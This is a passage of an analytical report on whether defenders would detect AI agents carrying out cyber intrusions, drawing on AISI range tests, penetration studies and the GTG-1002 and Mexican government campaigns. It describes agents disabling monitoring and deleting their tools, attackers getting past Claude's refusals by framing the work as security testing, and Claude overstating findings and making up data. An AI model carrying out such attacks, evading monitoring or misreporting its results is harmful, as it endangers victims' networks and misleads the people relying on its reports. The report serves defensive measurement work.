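In Schwartau's terms, D + R is infinite on this range because nobody detects the attack or responds to it. The agent can keep going until it finishes or uses up its budget.

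To estimate roughly how much the missing defenders could matter, suppose that the newer Mythos checkpoint's true success rate is 60%, and that defenders had the same independent chance of detecting and removing it at each of the 32 steps.

| Chance of detection and removal at each step | Attempts that reach the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The real chance of detection per step is unknown and may lie outside the range in this table. The calculation also assumes that the agent would behave the same way if defenders were present. An agent told to avoid attention might be less likely to be detected at each step, but it might also take longer or fail more often. AISI gave the models no reason to be careful, so neither their success on this range nor any conspicuous behaviour there shows whether they could have succeeded discreetly.

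AISI itself wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It also recommended security basics, including comprehensive logging. That is good advice for other reasons, such as cheaper recovery, but The Last Ones provides no evidence for it because AISI did not compare networks with and without good logs.

In April AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In July it reported that its ranges still lacked such defences. Its next range added endpoint protection and a much better-built network, but still no response. (Other researchers have put AI defenders into their ranges, and a later section covers the results.)

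### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from this range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

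No one deliberately built an attack path into Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the aim as finding out whether a model could discover and exploit a path by itself in a network whose designers had planned for likely threats and had the design reviewed for security. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective. An agent that failed on Zero Energy might therefore have had no route to find, whereas one that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that exists.

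The network has three separate administrative domains, which Microsoft calls Active Directory forests, for corporate work, management and research. An intruder who takes control of one does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for privileged work, which helps keep their passwords off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, so an intruder cannot easily read or alter it. It also has single sign-on and endpoint protection. Most of these measures are what Lee calls architecture, and only endpoint protection is meant partly to detect intruders.

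The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it. To succeed, they had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI gave them only this objective, so it did not ask them to avoid detection. It also ran every test with the internet off. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had tightened its rules on internet access after an incident it reported in August.

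| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. The five hours reported in several headlines was the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long.

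The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate on this range could be as low as 78%, by the usual 95% confidence standard. Even that rate would be far higher than AISI expected, since it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

When an attack has many steps, a smaller improvement at each step can take an agent from no successes to success every time. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps, and cannot recover from a failure, would complete a 20-step attack about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the attack 82% of the time. The same models also show large but less extreme gains on tests outside AISI's network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that success on its easy challenges with real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on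 its hard challenges from 17% to 39%.

AISI reported that the Astra models worked like security researchers. They formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, combined findings from different machines, and wrote or repaired tools as needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It gives some support to the forecast by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that agents will act in ways that known signatures do not match, because no detection rule can describe a technique that nobody has used before. But failed experiments on a live server may leave errors in its logs. Records from the network's machines could show whether the new techniques did more to hide the agents than the errors did to expose them.

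### Endpoint protection without a security team

According to Zorz, Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection but had no SOC and no human or AI incident response. Even an early, accurate alert therefore could not end a run. Endpoint protection could help only by blocking actions itself, which counts as automated prevention in this report. In the 23 completed Astra runs, it did not block enough to stop the models from reaching their goal.

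The solve rates do not show what the endpoint protection detected or blocked, and Engadget, The Jakarta Post and Infosecurity Magazine do not report it either. This is the most important gap in the public account for logging and alerting, because very different events could have produced the same solve rates.

The software may have flagged nothing. Detection would then have failed, and a company with the same software would need better rules or other sources of data. Alternatively, the software may have raised accurate alerts in the first hour of every run. Passive defence would then have worked as intended, but nobody was there to read the alerts. The software may also have blocked many actions, forcing the models to look for other methods and adding hours to each run, though nobody was there to respond during the delay.

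The time of the first alert in each run would largely settle this. An alert one hour into GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would have left defenders more than 14 hours to investigate and isolate the affected machines, but one in the last ten minutes would probably have come too late for even a good team.

The runs are long enough that a team on duty all night would have many hours to act, but a team that works only in office hours could miss an attack entirely. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run that started at 6 p.m. on a weekday would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, when a team that arrived at nine might be opening its first alerts. A median GPT-6 Astra run that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish shortly after noon on Sunday.

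Lohn's formula converts these times into the chance of finishing before discovery. If defenders take 24 hours on average to discover and remove an intruder, and discovery is equally likely at any moment, an attack lasting 42.6 hours has a 17% chance of finishing first, and one lasting 15.4 hours has a 53% chance. The faster model would be about three times as likely to succeed against the same defenders, although both models solved the undefended range every time. If the defenders took only four hours on average, the 15.4-hour attack would succeed about 2% of the time, but one as quick as the fastest run would succeed about 27% of the time.

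These averages are invented, and only the attack times come from AISI. A real agent might be slower if it had to avoid attention, or faster if its operator paid for more computing power.

GTG-1002 targeted about thirty organisations. Attacking that many once each, at $168 per attack, would cost roughly $5,000. Real networks would not all take the same effort as Zero Energy, but at this price computing costs would hardly limit a criminal group, let alone a state. The defenders would have to investigate all thirty intrusions separately.

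### How much the caveats matter

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas the public versions refuse many requests for help with attacks. OpenAI reports that in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's refusals, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. An attacker could rephrase a refused request, but a long intrusion may require many requests, and OpenAI's monitoring may detect the pattern. The safeguards would probably make such an attack harder, though AISI's test cannot measure by how much.

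Safeguards also apply mainly to models that a company runs on its own servers. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and an attacker can then remove its safeguards. AISI reported in July that the best open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber capability with the leading models, which was 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects that open-weight models will reach the capability seen on Zero Energy at some point in 2027, according to Diario TI. Safeguards are therefore a reason for a company planning its defences to expect fewer attackers of this kind for now, but they do not change what its logs would record during an attack.

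Some of the caveats concern the network itself. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well with its virtual machine setup. These included Credential Guard, which helps protect login secrets from intruders. Its absence might have mattered a great deal, since the models' task was to obtain an administrator's password in scrambled form, but only repeating the test with it switched on could show that. The software updates also dated from before September, and AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, so the systems were at least ten weeks behind, although many real companies are no more up to date.

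The most serious flaw was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal servers directly. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login details, but AISI accepts that they started from "assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from the internet. The error also let them skip a stage at which a monitored company might have caught them.

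Real networks also contain unnoticed mistakes, and AISI's own review missed this one, so the test can fairly be defended as realistic. However, it does not support the stronger claim that the models defeated the design the reviewers approved, because the network the models attacked differed from that design.

Zero Energy was also small and entirely on-premises. It had no cloud identity services, no real users and none of the old systems that working companies accumulate. Haigh noted that it may have been more secure than many live networks, and the absence of old systems is one likely reason. But the range also lacked the security tools that cloud providers offer, so in that respect it was less well defended than some live networks.

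The absence of real users matters most for future tests of detection, which need realistic everyday activity as well as defenders. If AISI had added a security team to this network, almost all the unusual activity would have come from the agent. Analysts would have had few harmless late-night logins to rule out, so Axelsson's problem of false alarms would hardly have arisen. A team could do well on such a range and still miss the same agent in a company of five thousand people.

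The goal was also narrow, since a run ended once the models had recovered the password in its scrambled form. An intruder in a real company would still have to find and copy valuable data, or otherwise disrupt the business, and those actions take time and can set off further alerts. But administrative control of the research systems would put an intruder in a strong position to do all of this, so the solved runs covered much of the difficult work.

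These caveats limit the finding, but it is still significant. Two models with their safeguards off, starting inside a carefully built network, repeatedly took control of its best-protected part, and neither the network's architecture nor its endpoint protection stopped them. A company that relied on those measures alone should not assume that it would do better.

### AISI's "floor" and the NCSC's response

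AISI called the result a rapid advance in cyber capability since April in its post about the test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It also described its estimate of the models' abilities as conservative, "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post). This was partly because the new research behaviour made AISI think the models can do more than it had measured. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could also improve the results.

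These reasons all concern how much ability AISI drew out of the models, so they support calling the result a floor for what the models can do under the same conditions. Correcting the router, switching the Windows protections back on or adding a security team could each lower the success rate, so 100% is not a floor for attacks on a defended network.

The NCSC responded the same day with Haigh's post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that they provide no "evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". AISI likewise lists avoiding or outpacing a security team among the barriers that a real attacker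 would still face. Mathur doubts that those barriers would meaningfully stop an attack, but the Zero Energy results do not support that view, because AISI did not include a security team.

Irregular's evaluation did include evasion, along with simulated network attacks and the search for software flaws, in a set of 22 well-defined tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. But that total is not a score for evasion alone, and results on separate tasks do not give the probability of getting past analysts during an attack that lasts many hours.

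Diario TI reports Haigh's view that the attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The need to react in time follows directly from Schwartau's condition. Zero Energy did not test whether the attacks would be detectable, so that claim rests on Haigh's expert judgement. It is plausible, because a 15-hour intrusion would probably involve a lot of activity.

He was more immediately concerned about British organisations, because he thought the newest models could, or probably can, breach some of them without human help. He advised treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. His recommendations cover every term in Schwartau's condition. Removing unnecessary internet access and fixing flaws within hours would slow or prevent an attack. Continuous monitoring would speed up detection, and being able to isolate compromised systems without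 stopping critical services would speed up the response. He also wanted organisations to take old systems offline if they could not scan, update or monitor them properly, since an intruder on such a machine might leave no useful record.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said that the urgency was new. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to start some runs outside the network and others inside it. Mathur does not mention a security team when describing these plans. An exercise that AISI ran on its own cloud platform provides more useful evidence than its ranges do of what monitoring picks up when an agent attacks.

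## Tests that recorded what the monitoring saw

AISI ran its cloud exercise on a copy of a system its researchers use, with the same monitoring as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, briefly describes what that monitoring flagged. Published attack tests rarely include this. They usually count the flaws an agent found or the steps it completed, so readers don't learn whether anyone would have noticed the agent.

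### An attack on a copy of AISI's own platform

Staff from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations, which are settings that give someone more access than the designers intended. They targeted a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. Developers use a staging copy to test changes before release. This one held no real data and was separate from the live platform, so the attack could not disrupt anyone's work. AISI says the copy's detection systems exactly mirrored those of the live platform, so they are a much better sample of working defences than The Last Ones, which had none.

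AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. The attacker could be a dishonest employee or an outsider who had taken over an employee's account. From there, the attacker tried to gain wider permissions, read other researchers' data and steal credentials. The exercise therefore left out the break-in and any alerts it might raise.

The teams tried three methods, which would have given the monitoring very different amounts of activity to examine. In one, a coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code. This can be done without touching the running platform, so monitoring there might have nothing to flag. In another, an agent worked alone in the staging copy, starting with a researcher's permissions and trying to reach information that a researcher should not see. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and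 approved each action before it ran.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the models had rated them, or not exploitable in practice. The code review was the easiest method to start, but it became the most labour-intensive because senior staff had to spend so much time sorting the reports.

Both of the other methods found a real weakness in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to reach other people's workloads and data without those people doing anything. One model found this route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the problem.

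A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor program on the machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as abnormal. The flagged behaviour included repeated attempts to assume credentials (to act with another identity's permissions) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

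### One product flagged some of the activity and the other flagged none

The comparison shows that coverage differs greatly between products. A company with only the basic system would have received no warning, however attentive its analysts were, because that system apparently covered none of the agent's route.

The basic system may have worked as its makers intended. AISI does not name it or list the events that trigger its alerts. The attacker started with a valid account, and a misconfiguration by definition permits the actions that exploit it, so many of the log entries may have looked like a researcher using permissions the platform had granted. The logs may have recorded the attack even without an alert, but AISI does not report whether investigators could have reconstructed it from them.

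The advanced system's result is harder to interpret. AISI gives neither the number of actions the agent took nor the number of alerts, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. It also doesn't report when the alerts appeared or in which run. If they came while the agent was still exploring, a security team might have had time to remove it before it reached anyone's data. But if they came from a different run that never found the five-step route, the successful attack may have raised none.

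Finding a route usually takes more activity than using a known one. Suppose monitoring has an independent 5% chance of flagging each action. An agent that takes 100 actions to find a route has a 99% chance of setting off at least one alert, but an intruder who already knows the route and can follow it in five actions has a 23% chance. Repeated attempts to assume credentials look more like searching than following a known route. The advanced system might therefore do worse against an intruder who had learned the route elsewhere.

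The staging copy was probably also quieter than the live platform, where researchers run their own experiments, so unexpected traffic would have stood out more, as it would on Zero Energy. AISI does not report how many false alarms the advanced system raises on the live platform.

AISI's account gives no sign that the agent tried to hide or was told to avoid alerts. This makes the basic system look worse, because it missed an agent that apparently wasn't trying to stay unnoticed. It also makes the advanced system's result less impressive, because a more careful agent might have avoided the conspicuous behaviour.

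The exercise tested whether software would raise an alert, not how people would respond to one. AISI's security team took part, so at least some of those who would normally worry about an alert knew where it came from. AISI does not describe an analyst opening an alert, investigating it and cutting off the agent.

### Searching that the victim's monitoring cannot see

AISI points to a similar case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons over a month, in which nine government organisations used AI models to scan their public source code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Both exercises used AI to find flaws, but the GC3 teams did not attack a running network, so their work produced no alerts and did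 not test whether defenders could stop an intruder.

The study matters for detection mainly because an attacker could scan the same code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre acknowledges that publishing code lets attackers examine it. An attacker who studies a copy on their own computer leaves nothing in the logs of the service that runs the code. An agent could therefore do part of its searching before it connects to the monitored network, and defenders would have fewer actions to detect.

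GC3 also reports that it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. This is reassuring only if the organisations' logs would have recorded an exploit, and GC3 does not describe which records the teams checked. It warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them, and that weak review leaves the extra work to security teams that are already overstretched. Some of those teams may also have to read alerts.

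### A university that let flagged actions proceed

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) comes closer to testing a working defence. The researchers ran agents on a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and report the flaws, worked on the same networks. The agents were six existing systems and the researchers' own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other models and can run several at once. The agents and professionals all had student-level permissions. The better of two ARTEMIS versions found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

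The university's defences flagged at least some of this activity. Its IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions that would otherwise have been blocked. A member of the research team watched each agent and could stop it by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection, while someone from the IT department watched the network's logs. The ranking therefore reflects how many flaws the agents and professionals could find while the defenders partly held back. It isn't evidence that ARTEMIS evaded the monitoring.

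The study's main text does not give the number of flagged actions or divide them between agents and people. The design was well suited to such a comparison, because the agents and the professionals worked from the same kind of virtual machine and the researchers recorded what they did. A time and a source for each flag would have shown whether agents attract more attention than skilled people.

Some of ARTEMIS's behaviour suggests that AI agents might set off more alerts than human professionals. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent another agent to probe the target in the background. It also mistook failed logins with default passwords for successful ones, and detection rules often cover failed logins. However, the best professionals were more likely to go deeper into the network after finding a flaw, which can also set off alerts.

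Even a full count would need careful reading, because the university required intrusion detection, advanced endpoint protection and central logging only on systems it rated as moderate or high risk. An attack on a low-risk machine might have raised no flag because no detection software was running there.

The professionals could spread their work over four days, whereas ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. Lin and colleagues scored only its first ten hours, to match the professionals' working time. A team that read its alerts once each morning would have had several chances to notice a professional who spread the work out, but perhaps only one to notice ARTEMIS before it finished.

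Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test lacked realistic defensive conditions. They plan to connect their recording system to software that security teams use to collect and search logs, which could supply the missing count.

### Familiar traces in a Windows laboratory

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026), produced for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, examined lateral movement in an isolated Windows network built to resemble a company's. Five models started from a machine that the attacker already controlled and tried to reach a protected file elsewhere. In the simpler of two scenarios, three models completed all nine tasks in an expert's plan, taking between 17 and 33 minutes. When the models made their own plans, the best run completed 19 of the 20 tasks in its plan, in about 82 minutes. When they also started without background information about the network,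 the best run completed 16 of 20, in a little over three hours. These are the best of several runs of each kind, so a typical attempt did worse.

The agents left plenty of evidence. Mamun and colleagues list repeated script execution, attempts to read login secrets from a machine's memory, logins with stolen password data and misuse of shared folders. They note that these actions correspond directly to events that standard endpoint protection and log-analysis tools look for. At least for the models in the study, this counts against the prediction that agents will behave in ways no existing rule matches.

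But a match between an agent's behaviour and what a tool looks for does not guarantee an alert, because the tool may be missing from that machine or its threshold may be set too high. Mamun and colleagues did not count alerts, and they leave measuring detectability to future work. The laboratory had no security team to learn of the attack or intervene.

Failed attempts would probably have made the agents easier to notice. In one successful run, an agent needed four attempts to turn off the protection on its target machine, and in another run, a single installation took nine attempts. There is reason not to rely on such mistakes, because all five models are older than the ones that solved Zero Energy, and newer models may make fewer mistakes and so leave fewer traces.

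The expert's plan also included some steps to conceal the attack. It began by switching off antivirus and live monitoring on the target machine, and ended by deleting the attacker's tools and switching the monitoring back on. An investigator who later examined only that machine might find little. If the machine had been copying its logs to a central server, as the NIST guidance advises, the record of the switch-off could have survived. Responding in time to even a prompt alert would have been harder, because the fastest run finished all nine tasks in 17 minutes.

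Mamun and colleagues have published the complete execution logs from both scenarios. The logs record the agents' commands and the results, so they show the attacker's side. Another laboratory could repeat the same actions on a monitored network, without waiting for an agent to rediscover them, and count the alerts.

### Ensign's ten models

Ensign InfoSecurity, a cyber security company, tested newer models and published its results in August 2026. Jawa Pos' *AI Canggih kini Bisa Jalankan Serangan Siber, Biaya jadi Senjata Baru Hacker* reports that the company screened more than 150 publicly available models and gave ten of them the same eight attack goals in sequence. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, all ten broke into the test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task". At least half then struggled to steal login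 details and move between systems consistently.

Adithya Nugraputra, head of consulting at Ensign InfoSecurity's Indonesian business, concluded that effective detection and response can still be a significant obstacle after an intruder gets in. This is plausible, because an agent that keeps failing stays inside longer and may leave more log entries. But neither newspaper reports alert counts or mentions defenders who knew about the test or could intervene, so his conclusion seems to be inferred from the models' weaknesses rather than measured. Ensign sells outsourced security operations, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

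An attacker can also choose the best model instead of an average one. Jawa Pos reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 achieved high success rates on seven of the eight goals. AISI describes GLM 5.2 as an open model, so attackers could run it without a company monitoring their requests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of Ensign's strongest performers, but it failed every run on Zero Energy, which two newer models solved. The best agents may therefore already be better at the later stages than these results suggest.

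### What a proper detection measurement would report

None of these tests provides a detection rate.

| Test | Alerts counted | Defenders knew | Someone could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cloud exercise | No, only examples | Yes, AISI's security team took part | A person approved each action in one method; AISI does not describe this for the autonomous agent |
| GC3 code scans | No intrusion to detect | Yes, they ran the scans | No intrusion to stop |
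| ARTEMIS | None in the main text | Yes | Yes, researchers could stop the agents and IT staff reviewed flagged actions |
| *Autonomous Adversary* | No | No security team | No security team |
| Ensign | None in press accounts | Press accounts do not say | Press accounts do not say |

Collecting the necessary records is feasible. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranks models by their ability to attack, and Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* explains that the firm checks their progress against network traffic, security logs, intrusion-detection sensors and transcripts of the attacks. It uses these records to confirm how far a model really got. By comparing the times in the same records, evaluators could find out which actions raised an alert and how far the agent had got by then. (The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm launched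 the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, so independent evaluators would be better placed to publish such a comparison.)

A useful measurement would follow each run from the agent's first action to its removal, and compare the times of the first log entry, the first alert, an analyst's recognition of the intrusion, and containment with the time the agent reached its goal. A single "detection rate" can hide most of this. Suppose evaluators run an agent 20 times. Software raises an alert in 18 runs, analysts recognise the intrusion in 9, and they cut off the agent before it reaches its goal in 6. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% detection, even though the agent succeeded in 14 runs.

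How certain these results are also depends on the number of runs. With 6 successful containments in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. AISI does not say how many runs the basic system's result is based on. If the system flagged nothing in a single run, its true chance of flagging a run could still be as high as 95%, by the usual statistical standard. Ten independent runs without an alert would lower that limit to 26%, and thirty to about 10%.

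Evaluators would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise a product could do well by flagging everything. The test would need realistic everyday activity, including legitimate AI agents if the organisation uses them, and some periods without an attack. The analysts should not know whether or when an attack will come. A separate observer could still stop an agent that became dangerous, as in the ARTEMIS study, where the researchers had their own monitor in addition to the university's IT staff.

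The agent's instructions also need to vary. In one group of runs, the agent could be given only its goal, and in another it could also be told to avoid detection. Comparing the two would show how much the agent can hide, and how much hiding slows it down or reduces its success. Human professionals working on the same network would provide a baseline, since a product that misses an agent may miss a skilled person just as often. Evaluators could publish these results by stage of attack without revealing the detection rules or the actions they missed.

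AISI plans to repeat its cloud exercise as models improve. It already has a staging copy with working detection systems and an agent that can navigate it. The next exercise could properly measure detection if AISI recorded the time of every alert and put analysts on duty who did not know when the agent would start.

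## Attack campaigns in which criminals and states used AI agents

A real attack can test monitoring more fairly than an exercise in which the security team takes part, because victims do not know when the attack will start. But victims rarely publish their logs and alerts. Most public accounts of attacks involving AI come from AI companies, security companies and government spokespeople, who say much more about the attacker than about the defence.

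These accounts often blur three claims that need different evidence. The first, that attackers used AI, may mean only that a model wrote some of their code. The second, that the AI acted autonomously, means that it worked as an agent, which the attackers' exchanges with the model can establish. The third, that the AI defeated detection, means that something the AI did caused the victim's monitoring to miss the intrusion or analysts to recognise it too late. Establishing this requires the victim's own records.

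### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the operation, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. These details come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November as a full report and a shorter post.

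The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, roughly 25 of the 30 attacks failed.

The use of AI is well established, because the attackers ran the operation through Anthropic's product and the company could examine their requests. The evidence for autonomy is also fairly strong, though people made the main decisions. They chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates in its shorter post that each intrusion campaign had perhaps four to six such decisions.

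Between these decisions the agents could work for hours. The full report gives typical times for two parts of an attack:

| Part of the attack | Agent's work | Human review | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan to exploring the victim's network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | about 3–4% |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | about 4–5% |

(The last column compares the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.)

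Anthropic's best-known figure is that the AI did 80–90% of the work, leaving 10–20% to people. That is well above people's share of the time in both examples, so the estimate must cover more than reviewing results, perhaps choosing targets and building the software. Anthropic does not define what it counted, and it applies the percentage to "tactical" work in its report but to the whole campaign in its post. The figure is best read as a rough estimate that the agents did most of the hands-on work.

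Anthropic based the estimate partly on the pace of the requests, which its post originally gave as thousands per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but each victim would have seen only part of the activity. Three requests a second, spread evenly over thirty targets, would be one every ten seconds for each target. Some requests to Claude would also have involved analysing stolen data without touching the victim's network.

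Human approval can also give defenders more time. If an agent finishes reconnaissance at midnight and its operator approves the next stage at nine in the morning, the attack takes nine hours longer, which in Schwartau's terms increases P by nine hours and leaves D and R the same. The agents in this campaign kept track of their work across sessions spanning several days, so at least some victims would probably have had time to respond if they had recognised the intrusion early.

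The operators also had to check Claude's claims. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models obtained a real administrator password in every completed run on Zero Energy, so the obstacle has probably shrunk since 2025.

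Claude's false claims also make the campaign harder to reconstruct. Anthropic could see what the attackers did with Claude, but Claude's account of a break-in was not reliable evidence that the break-in had happened. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions but does not explain how. The victims' logs would have been the best check on Claude's claims.

### What the thirty targets noticed

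Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring its own customers. The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by presenting their work as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic does not say when the activity began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

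Anthropic's account does not cover what the targets noticed. Some may have received alerts and removed the intruder before Anthropic contacted them, while others may have learned of the attack only from Anthropic. It is also unclear why some intrusions failed. A security team may have stopped some of them, automated prevention may have blocked others, and in some cases the agent may have found no way in. Only the first explanation would be evidence that people had acted on an alert.

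After stealing credentials, Claude tried them on several kinds of internal system, including logging infrastructure. Anthropic does not report whether any of these logins succeeded or whether the attackers changed any records. If they did change records, even a victim that kept thorough logs might be unable to work out what had happened.

Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude but did not remove it from the networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had handed continuing access to other teams after the first stage. Those teams could have carried on without Claude, so the victims still had to find and remove that access.

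The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that the company released little technical evidence. It named no victims and published no transcripts of the attackers' sessions. It also published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80–90% estimate or the attribution to China, and an organisation that Anthropic did not notify cannot check whether the group attacked it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends in the same report that security teams adopt AI for defence.

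Some of these omissions are reasonable. Naming victims could harm them, and transcripts could help other attackers. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, so file fingerprints would also have matched many legitimate testers. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which partly answers the criticism, and it acknowledges that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. But none of this would have prevented it from publishing an anonymous timeline of one intrusion, with the victim's first log entry, first alert and response, to show whether the victim's monitoring worked.

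In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The team argued that the campaign stood out for its scaffolding, the code and tools around the model that let the model link the stages of an attack. The analysis supports the claim about autonomy but is not evidence that the attack was hard to detect.

### The Mexican government and a water utility

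In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an attacker's files from a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The campaign had begun in December 2025, and the attacker had stolen large amounts of government data and civilian records. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports the findings, which are based on more than 350 of the recovered files.

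SecurityWeek also credits Gambit with first uncovering the campaign. Dragos does not say whether any of the Mexican organisations had noticed the intruder before then, or what their logs and alerts recorded. The campaign lasted into a third month, so detection or response plausibly failed, but an organisation may have removed the intruder from its own network while the campaign continued elsewhere.

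The files leave little doubt that the attacker used AI. Most were AI-generated malicious scripts, and they included a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see the whole attack.

The attacker directed Claude more closely than GTG-1002 did. Dragos describes an exchange of prompts and responses in which Claude planned the intrusion and improved its tools based on what had worked. At the water utility, though, the attacker had asked Claude to gather information from the office network and had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude itself found a server linking that network to the utility's industrial systems, judged it a valuable target and researched ways to get in. Jay Deen, a Dragos analyst, told Cybersecurity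 Dive (2026) that the AI had "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment". GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had chosen their target organisations themselves, although Claude identified valuable systems inside them.

Claude then made many automated password guesses against the server. All of them failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. Large numbers of failed logins are among the easiest activity for monitoring to flag. Dragos does not say whether the utility's software recorded these attempts, raised an alert or locked the account, so it is unclear whether an analyst would have had anything to read.

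Dragos concludes that organisations with industrial systems need monitoring and the ability to respond, because prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. Dragos sells industrial network monitoring, so it benefits from this advice. In this case, prevention worked at the industrial server because none of the guesses matched the password. The argument for detection is stronger for the office network, where the attacker had already gained extensive access.

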